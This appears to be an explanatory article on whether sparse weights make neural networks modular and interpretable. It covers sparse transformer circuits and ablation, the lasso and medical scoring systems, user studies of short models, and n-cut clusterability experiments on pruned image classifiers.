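# Weight sparsity, modularity and the interpretability of sparse networks

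## Sparse weights, modules and circuits: the basic terms

An artificial neural network has sparse weights when most of its connections have a strength of exactly zero. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that govern the network's long chain of simple calculations, and they are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. In an ordinary network, called a *dense model*, almost every weight differs from zero. Engineers have long removed weights to make networks smaller. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, want sparse networks for a different reason, which is that fewer connections may leave less to work out. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in a dense network connects to thousands of others, while the company aims for a few dozen connections per neuron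 in its experimental sparse models. Researchers disagree about whether sparsity makes a network understandable, whether sparse networks split into separate parts with separate jobs, and how much capability they lose.

### Weights, neurons and two kinds of sparsity

A *neuron* takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their weights fit into a grid, the *weight matrix* $W$, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. The whole layer then computes

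$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs and $b$ holds a constant for each neuron, its bias. With a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons, $W$ has a million entries.

Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every input. A network has *weight sparsity* if most entries of its weight matrices are exactly zero, so that each neuron has few connections. It has *activation sparsity* if few neurons are nonzero on any one input, however many connections they have. Either can occur without the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each input passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, yet Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class such models as dense, because nearly all their weights are nonzero. (Their own sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand.)

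The *L0* of a list of numbers is how many of them are nonzero, and the *L1* is the sum of their absolute values. For the list (3, 0, −1, 0), L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. L0 measures sparsity directly, but training works by following slopes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that L0 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives training nothing to follow. Researchers therefore often penalise L1, which pushes small entries to zero. However, L1 also falls when entries merely shrink, so a low L1 does not guarantee many zeros.

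### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps one vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. A layer "reads" from the stream when it takes its input from it through a weight matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result back. A residual channel is a single coordinate of the vector.

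Two kinds of layer do the work.

- An attention layer consists of several *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. Each head has weight matrices that turn a token's vector into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The head multiplies the query of one token with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what information moves.
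- An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the token's vector and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The units between $W_1$ and $W_2$ are what people usually mean by the neurons of a transformer. A typical layer has four times as many of them as the residual stream has channels.

*Layer normalization* rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters these layers. For many purposes, researchers can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, but it complicates experiments in which they switch off parts of a network. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, notes that when some activations are removed, layer normalization amplifies the rest, so a few neurons can make up for the missing ones.

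Elhage and colleagues also point out that if the residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Nothing in a dense transformer therefore ties a concept to a particular channel. Sparse weights remove most of this freedom, because almost any rotation would turn their zeros into nonzero numbers.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

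We can count the difference in a toy example. Suppose a network receives four inputs about a picture: whiskers, fur, wheels and windows. Each input is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent. The network has to produce a cat score (whiskers plus fur) and a car score (wheels plus windows). Between the inputs and outputs are two ReLU neurons, A and B, without biases. Here are two sets of weights that produce the correct scores.

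| | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | whiskers + fur | 2 × whiskers + 2 × fur + wheels + windows |
| Neuron B | wheels + windows | whiskers + fur + wheels + windows |
| Cat score | A | A − B |
| Car score | B | 2 × B − A |
| Nonzero weights, out of 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Connections that lead to the cat score | 3 | 10 |
| Routes from an input to the cat score | 2 | 8 |

Both networks give the same scores for all sixteen possible pictures. To explain the cat score in the sparse network, a reader only has to follow one connection back to A and two more to whiskers and fur. In the dense network, the connections lead back to both neurons and all four inputs, and the reader also has to calculate their combined effect. For example, wheels raise both A and B by 1, and the cat score subtracts B from A, so the two effects cancel. Wheels therefore don't affect the cat score, just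 as in the sparse network, but the reader can't tell this from any single weight and has to add up the effects along every route. Nobody can do this by eye in a network with many layers of a thousand neurons each.

Neuron A of the dense network responds to parts of cats and to parts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single thing is *monosemantic*. Real networks have many polysemantic neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper also explains why such neurons make a network harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be examined separately. A leading explanation for polysemantic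 neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each neuron then takes part in several features.

*Magnitude pruning*, the simplest way to delete weights from a network, removes those with the smallest absolute values. In the dense network, nine of the twelve weights have size 1 and three have size 2. Deleting the nine breaks every route from input to output, so both scores are zero for every picture. Pruning the dense network this way therefore does not produce the sparse one. People usually train a pruned network further to recover its accuracy, but that training also changes the network, which makes it harder to tell what the pruning alone did.

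### Circuits, and how to test them

In a graph of a network, a *node* is a single neuron or channel, and an *edge* is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A *circuit* is a subset of the nodes and edges that suffices for one behaviour. In the toy example, the circuit for the cat score has four nodes and three edges in the sparse network, and seven nodes and ten edges in the dense one.

Studies differ in what they count as a node. Gao and colleagues count every neuron, every attention channel, and every place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, so the smallest possible MLP circuit (one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel) has 3 nodes and 2 edges. In Zhang's image model, which has 74,160 nodes, the query, key and value of a whole attention head count as one node each. Other work treats entire heads or MLP layers as nodes. Circuits with the same number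 of nodes may therefore differ in size from one study to another.

"Pruning" also has two uses. It can mean removing weights from a model, which makes the model sparser, or removing nodes during a search for a circuit to find out which ones a behaviour doesn't need. The search leaves the model itself unchanged.

To support a claim that they have found a circuit, researchers need to intervene on the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says they should report what happens when they remove a node, replace its activation with a baseline value, or substitute the activation from another run. *Zero ablation* sets the node's activation to zero. *Mean ablation* fixes it at its average, which Gao and colleagues compute over the training data and Zhang computes over a set of validation images.

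The choice between zero and mean ablation matters even in the toy case. If every test picture shows either a complete cat or a complete car, never both, neuron B in the dense network always has the value 2. Zero ablation of B raises the cat score from 2 to 4 on cats and from 0 to 2 on cars, so B appears essential. Mean ablation replaces 2 with 2, which changes nothing, so B appears useless. On a picture with both a cat and a car, the correct cat score is still 2, but the network returns 4 if B is frozen at 2. A circuit that leaves B out therefore gives the right answers on the test pictures without computing them the way the full network does. *Faithfulness* is the term for how closely a circuit's computation matches the full model's.

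### Claims that need separate evidence

The sparse toy network has few weights, splits into a cat half and a car half with no connection between them, and is easy to read. An example like this suggests that sparse networks in general are more modular, that modular networks are easier to understand, and that sparse networks are easier to understand. People often conflate these three claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

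The word "modular" can describe a network's connections or the jobs its parts do. *RouterInterp* (2026) covers both by defining modularity as the organisation of a system into "functional, sparsely connected subunits". Zhang separates them. *Structural modularity* means that the graph of weights splits into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Researchers usually measure it with the normalized cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leaves the group. *Functional modularity* means that different parts of the network do different jobs. A network can have structural modularity without functional modularity if each job is spread across all the groups.

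The three claims can fail independently. If each of a thousand neurons is connected to ten others picked at random, the network is very sparse, but any way of dividing it in half cuts a large share of the connections. Two dense networks with no weights between them are as modular as possible, but a reader still has two dense networks to understand. Zhang reports a possible real example of a sparse network that is no easier to understand. Pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular, but the circuits behind its decisions contained no fewer nodes than before.

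"Easier to understand" also needs a measure, and the usual one is circuit size. Gao and colleagues count edges, and Zhang counts nodes. Size is a reasonable measure because a person has to go through the pieces one by one, but it is a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge of their own measure. A circuit of ten polysemantic neurons could well be harder to explain than one of thirty monosemantic neurons.

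Researchers who expect sparsity to help disagree about where to apply it. Some want all the weights to be sparse, so that each behaviour runs through a circuit short enough for a person to follow. Others would make only the last layer sparse and leave the other layers dense, so that each final decision depends on a few features. Supporters of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection carries a learned curve instead of a single number, want to remove most of those curves and read the rest as a formula. Another proposal is to keep the weights dense and make the activations sparse, which leaves only a few active features to explain on any given input. Sceptics of sparser weights expect pruning to thin out the connections everywhere but leave each decision dependent on as many neurons as before.

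## Why a short model is thought readable: sparse regression and scoring systems

The idea that a person can check a model if it has few terms comes from statistics, where it concerns models much simpler than neural networks. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p.$$

If most of a model's coefficients are zero, most inputs drop out, and a person can work out a prediction on paper. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, links this to a limit of the human mind, which can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

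Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and coefficients and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so Lipton doesn't accept that linear models are readable just because they are linear. A linear model with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The hope of turning a pruned network into a formula also rests on simulatability.

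### The lasso and best-subset selection

The standard way to fit a linear model, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. It almost never makes any of them exactly zero. Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, had two complaints about it. The coefficients vary a lot from one sample to the next, which hurts predictions, and an analyst with many inputs would often prefer a smaller set with the strongest effects. His *lasso* minimises the same sum of squares but puts a limit $t$ on the L1 of the coefficients:

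$$\min_{\beta} \sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t.$$

An equivalent version replaces the limit with a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$, added to half the sum of squares. A larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a smaller $t$.

The solution is simple if the inputs are orthonormal, which means that they are uncorrelated and all have length one. The problem then splits into a separate one for each coefficient. If least squares gives the value $b$, the lasso has to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-\beta)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$. Take a positive $b$ and raise $\beta$ from zero. The first term falls at the rate $b-\beta$ and the second rises at the rate $\lambda$, so it pays to continue until $\beta = b - \lambda$. If $b$ is smaller than $\lambda$, it never pays to start, and $\beta$ stays at zero. Negative values work the same way, which gives the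 *soft-thresholding* rule:

$$\hat\beta = \mathrm{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

*Best-subset selection* limits L0 directly. In its penalty version, each nonzero coefficient adds the same penalty $\lambda$, whatever its size. Dropping a coefficient $b$ adds $b^2/2$ to the error, so the method keeps it only if $|b|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, and does so without shrinking it. *Ridge regression*, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them all by the same proportion. Here is what the methods do to three least-squares coefficients with $\lambda = 0.5$.

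| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Lasso | 2.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Best subset | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Ridge | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The lasso and best-subset selection drop the same coefficient here, but they don't always. The lasso would shrink a least-squares coefficient of 0.8 to 0.3, whereas best-subset selection would remove it because its threshold is 1.

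People use the lasso mainly because best-subset selection is hard to compute. Eight inputs have 256 possible subsets, and fifty have more than a million billion. The lasso problem is convex, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best solution. Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, explains that among penalties on a power of the coefficients, only powers of 1 or less produce zeros and only powers of 1 or more are convex, so the lasso's L1 penalty is the only one that does both. He also warns against treating the lasso as just a substitute for best-subset selection, which predicts poorly unless the signal is very strong compared with the noise.

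Robert Tibshirani's main example is predicting the level of a prostate cancer marker from eight clinical measurements. The lasso and best-subset selection kept the same three: the cancer's volume, the prostate's weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. A doctor can judge whether three such terms make sense.

### Which variables survive

It is less clear that these are the three variables that matter. When Robert Tibshirani refitted the lasso to 200 resampled versions of the prostate data, the 90% intervals of six of the eight coefficients included zero. Prostate weight was one of the six, although the lasso had kept it. He describes a similar problem with best-subset selection, where small changes in the data can lead to a very different model.

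Correlated inputs make this worse. Suppose two inputs are almost copies of each other, such as a patient's weight on two different scales. A coefficient of 1 on the first and 0 on the second gives nearly the same predictions as 0.5 on each, and the L1 norm is 1 either way. Because the lasso scores these solutions almost equally, data from a few unusual patients can determine which scale ends up in the model. Proofs that the lasso finds the right variables rely on an assumption that rules out such cases. If we predict an irrelevant input from the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to clearly less than 1, but for a near-copy they add up to about 1. Ryan Tibshirani considers these assumptions even less believable than another set that he thinks unlikely to hold in any real problem.

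One response is *stability selection*, which fits the lasso many times to random halves of the data and keeps only the inputs selected in a large share of the fits. This removes inputs that were selected by chance. It helps less when two inputs are nearly identical, because each may be selected in only about half of the fits, and a strict threshold would then drop both.

Lipton has a different objection, which applies even if the selection is perfectly stable. Besides simulatability, he describes *decomposability*, where every input, coefficient and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A three-term model fails this test if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, because the reader can do the arithmetic without knowing what the numbers represent. (A sparse last layer on a deep network has the same problem, because its inputs are learned features.) Even with plain inputs, a coefficient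 can be misleading. Lipton's example is the association between vaccination and flu risk, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Leaving out variables to shorten a model can therefore change what the remaining coefficients mean.

### Scoring systems and rule lists

Doctors have long used an even simpler kind of sparse linear model, whose coefficients are small whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, give the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

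| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Recent congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 4 out of 6. A doctor can work this out without a computer and can see exactly what the score leaves out. Anyone who reads a model this short can criticize it. Rudin mentions a parole score from 1928 that gave people points for being a "recent immigrant", an item any reader would notice in such a list.

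A panel of physicians agreed on the points of CHADS₂ without fitting them to data. Other medical scores come from a fitted model with its coefficients rounded, which can do real damage. Three coefficients of 0.4 all round to zero, for instance, although together they add 1.2 to the score of a patient with all three conditions. Ustun and Rudin's method, SLIM, searches for the best whole numbers from the start. It chooses coefficients, typically between −10 and 10, that minimise

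$$\text{share of cases misclassified} \; + \; C_0\,\|\beta\|_0 \; + \; \epsilon\,\|\beta\|_1.$$

Here $\|\beta\|_0$ and $\|\beta\|_1$ are the L0 and L1 norms of the coefficients. $C_0$ is the largest loss of accuracy allowed for removing one term. With $C_0 = 0.01$, a term stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. $\epsilon$ is so small that it only breaks ties, for example in favour of $x_1 + x_2$ over $2x_1 + 2x_2$, which makes the same predictions. Users can also impose hard limits, such as at most ten terms or a maximum false alarm rate. The optimisation problem is much harder than the lasso's, though Ustun and Rudin report that SLIM can produce accurate scores within minutes.

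The same approach works for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions and make a prediction at each end point, or leaf. Rudin proposes minimising the share of errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Older algorithms add questions one at a time and remove the unhelpful ones afterwards, and by her account they may end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. An algorithm called CORELS finds the best *rule list*, a tree with a single long branch. From criminal records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

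- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this model's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 factors.

Sparsity matters for trees because the number of leaves can grow quickly with depth. A tree with ten questions on every path can have 1,024 leaves. A person could easily follow one prediction through it but could hardly take in the whole model. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to reach a single prediction.

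### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin uses examples like COMPAS to argue that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly. The usual alternative is to keep a black box and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. She objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. It may also match the black box's predictions but misstate the reasons for them. If a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of its outputs even though the model never uses race.

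Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes, an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model. Rudin calculates that if people enter 1% of answers wrongly, more than half of all surveys with 130 factors will contain at least one error. With only the rule list's three inputs (age, sex and prior offences), about 3% would.

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something. In her project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data. She also argues that because a limited amount of data can't single out one best model, there is often a large set of almost equally accurate models, which she calls the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied this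 set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

Under this argument, which Rudin presents as a theory, simple models are likely but not guaranteed to exist. Her evidence is that very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform about equally well on the same data. However, if there are many good models, they may include several short ones that use different variables. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. It also means that a reader of the chosen model learns exactly how it makes predictions, but not which variables matter in the world.

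Rudin doesn't claim that sparsity always makes a model readable. She writes that sparsity in pixels makes no sense for images, and instead recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. Her strongest evidence therefore comes from problems where people have already defined meaningful inputs, whereas a neural network normally has to learn them.

### Experiments on what people do with short models

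Researchers have also tested whether people do better with short models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to run models by hand and work out how a prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people also make better use of a short model. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients ("clear") or didn't ("black box"). Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model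 differed. The two-feature model calculated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

People who saw this formula were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001 in the first experiment). Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those shown a black box. Fewer features therefore made the model much easier to simulate, provided people could see how it worked. But having fewer features didn't lead people to follow the model more closely when it was right. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates differed from the model's prediction by about as much with the clear two-feature model as with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), although copying the prediction would have made them more accurate.

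To test whether people caught the model's mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this inflated price less than people given a black box did, and the researchers used the later experiments to investigate why.

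| Experiment | Participants | Change in design | Effect of showing the coefficients on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature models only; half the people got a warning about the unusual layout | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001); no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

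The pattern suggests that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. The number of features had no significant effect on corrections in the first experiment (p = 0.29), but it did in the second and third (p = 0.045 and p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect overall and left the eight-feature models out of the fourth experiment.

The participants were laypeople who priced one apartment after another with one kind of model, so experts or other tasks could give different results. The experimenters came up with the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the coefficients, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The short formula helped the experimenters, who were looking for flaws in the model, but not the participants, who were using it to make decisions.

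## The case from clusters: trained and pruned weights fall into groups

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of weights in a neural network one by one, even after pruning has removed nine-tenths of them. A network made of nearly separate parts would be easier to understand, because a person could study one part at a time and then work out how they fit together. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such parts using only the weights, without considering what any neuron responds to. They found that many trained networks split into groups more cleanly than chance would predict, though usually not by much.

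### The normalized cut

The method first turns the network into a graph whose nodes are the input pixels, the neurons and the outputs. The strength of each edge is the absolute value of its weight. The graph leaves out biases and any neuron whose weights have all been pruned.

Now suppose we divide the nodes into $k$ groups, $X_1$ to $X_k$. The *normalized cut*, or n-cut, of this division is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

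$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the edge strengths at every node in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice (once at each end) and an edge that leaves the group counts once. Each term is the share of the group's volume that comes from edges leaving the group.

An example network has two inputs, i1 and i2, and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2. The weights on i1–h1 and i2–h2 are 0.9, and those on i1–h2 and i2–h1 are 0.1. The calculation for the groups {i1, h1} and {i2, h2} is as follows.

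| | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | All four weights 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge strength leaving each group | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Volume of each group | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Share leaving each group | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| n-cut | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Two groups with no edges between them would have an n-cut of 0. If we assigned the nodes of a large, evenly connected network to $k$ equal groups at random, about $(k-1)/k$ of each group's edge strength would leave it, and the n-cut would be about $k-1$. An n-cut therefore means little without the number of groups. Dividing it by $k$ gives the average share of edge strength that leaves a group, which is easier to interpret. Definitions also vary. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the sum, so the first network above would score 0.1 instead of 0.2.

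### Finding the groups

A large network has too many possible divisions to try them all, and no known fast method always finds the one with the lowest n-cut. Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering*, which solves an easier version of the problem. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and strongly connected nodes tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm treats each node's $k$ numbers as coordinates, and the standard *k-means* procedure then groups nodes that lie close together.

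In the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the first eigenvector gives all four nodes the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second gives +1 to i1 and h1 and −1 to i2 and h2, which are the two groups. In larger networks the result is only an approximation, so a high n-cut may mean that the network has no clean division or that the algorithm missed it.

### Why the comparison is with shuffled weights

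A sparse graph can have a low n-cut by chance, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that training has organised the weights. If each neuron has only a few connections left, a clustering algorithm can often group it with most of its neighbours, even if the connections are random. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the entries of each weight matrix at random, zeros included, and run the same clustering on the shuffled copy. Each layer of the copy has the same weights and the same number of zeros as the original, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the difference must come from where the weights are.

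The four-node network's two strong and two weak weights can be arranged in six ways. The best n-cut is 0.2 in two of these arrangements and about 1.05 in the other four. A third of the shuffles would therefore match the original, so an n-cut of 0.2 would be no evidence of learned structure in a network this small.

Filan and colleagues call a low n-cut *absolute clusterability* and an n-cut lower than those of the network's shuffled copies *relative clusterability*. A network can have either without the other. Inception-V3, an image classifier, has the lowest n-cut of the large models they tested, 2.91 with twelve groups. They attribute this to its architecture, which is built from separate branches. Its shuffled copies average 2.94, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from the architecture.

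### Small fully connected networks

The group's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020, since marked by its authors as superseded), divided each multilayer perceptron (MLP) into four groups and compared each pruned network with 320 shuffled copies. A network no different from its shuffled copies would have a 1 in 321 chance of beating them all. When Filan and colleagues made the same comparison in 2021, all 20 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, beat every shuffled copy, as did 17 of the 20 trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

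For their main experiments, Filan and colleagues used twelve groups and 50 shuffles. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They trained each network, measured it, trained it further while pruning it to 90% sparsity, and measured it again. They trained some networks with *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. The table shows averages over five networks.

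| Data and training | Before pruning: trained | Before pruning: shuffled | After pruning: trained | After pruning: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.88 | 10.08 | 8.69 | 9.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 9.70 | 10.05 | 8.11 | 9.13 |

Each of the twenty networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, both before and after pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut in every row, but zeros in random places would have caused most of the drop. On MNIST without dropout, for example, the n-cut fell by 1.14 in the trained networks and by 0.98 in the shuffled ones. The gap between them grew from 0.14 to 0.30, and this growth is what pruning added beyond the effect of sparsity. With dropout the gap grew from 0.33 to 0.90, so pruning and dropout together had a much larger effect than either alone.

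Other ways of training gave very different results. MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty had an n-cut of 10.06 on MNIST after pruning, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. None of the L1 networks split better than its shuffled copies on either dataset. Filan and colleagues don't explain this, but an L1 penalty tends to leave a few strong weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling would scatter the strong weights, and some would form small clumps that are easy to cut off, whereas in a trained network they have to form routes from the pixels to the outputs. Whatever the reason, two networks with the same number of zeros may differ greatly in how well they split.

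### Convolutional networks and ImageNet models

Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. In the graph of a CNN, the nodes are channels, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs. Filan and colleagues set the strength of the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute weights in the filter that links them. They leave the input and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

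The evidence for clusters is weaker in these networks. Of 40 small CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and then pruned, none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, and most had a higher n-cut than the shuffled average. The evidence was stronger for VGG-16, a larger CNN, when it was trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then pruned. All five networks trained with dropout alone had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version (an average of 6.34 against 7.98), as did four of the five that combined dropout with an L2 penalty on large weights. No VGG network trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, whether or not it was pruned.

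Filan and colleagues also tested six models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared each model with 100 shuffled versions of itself.

| Model | n-cut | Average of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
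| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Five of the models had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect can still be small. ResNet-34's n-cut is less than 1% below the average of its shuffles, yet this is a gap of more than 50 standard deviations because the shuffles differ so little from one another. These models were also used as their makers had trained them, without the pruning of the smaller experiments, so they are evidence about how training affects weights, not about sparsity.

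### What produces the groups

Adjusting weights many times might create groups even if the network learns nothing. To check this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn. Training didn't change the n-cuts, and after pruning they matched those of the shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 20 made no difference. With only 3,000 random images, however, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than every shuffle, averaging 8.75 against 9.15.

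Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters form as a by-product of learning or memorising. Random pictures with random labels contain no sub-tasks that a group of neurons could handle, yet the gap was at least as large as on real digits without dropout. A gap of that size therefore can't be evidence that a network has divided a problem into meaningful parts.

In another control, Filan and colleagues tested whether the groups come only from which weights pruning removes or also from the sizes of the weights that remain. They kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning removes weights in a pattern that favours groups. The trained networks had lower n-cuts still, so the sizes of the surviving weights also contribute.

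Filan and colleagues suspected that groups arise when parts of a network compute different things independently. They built a dataset in which each image shows two digits side by side, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could process the two halves separately and combine the results at the end. In the comparison dataset, both halves show the same digit and the answer is that digit, so there is less need to process the halves separately. After pruning, networks trained on sums had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 for networks trained on the comparison dataset. When pictures of clothes replaced the digits, the difference between the two datasets nearly vanished (0.41 against 0.35).

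A similar test went against the idea. When Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count, the n-cut fell between the values for the two datasets alone. They had expected different regions of the network to handle the two kinds of picture and the n-cut to be lower than for either dataset alone. They warn that the line pictures are artificial and may not tell us much about other data.

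### How separate the groups are

The 2020 paper describes the networks as still rather monolithic in absolute terms, despite its title. The 2021 figures support this description. Before training, MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of the edge strength at a typical group's nodes led out of the group. The share was still 68% for pruned Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout, the most clusterable row of the MLP table. Someone who studied one group in isolation would miss most of its connections. Filan and colleagues conclude only that clusterability is common, which gives "hope that networks are also in some sense modular", and they note that they tested only image classifiers.

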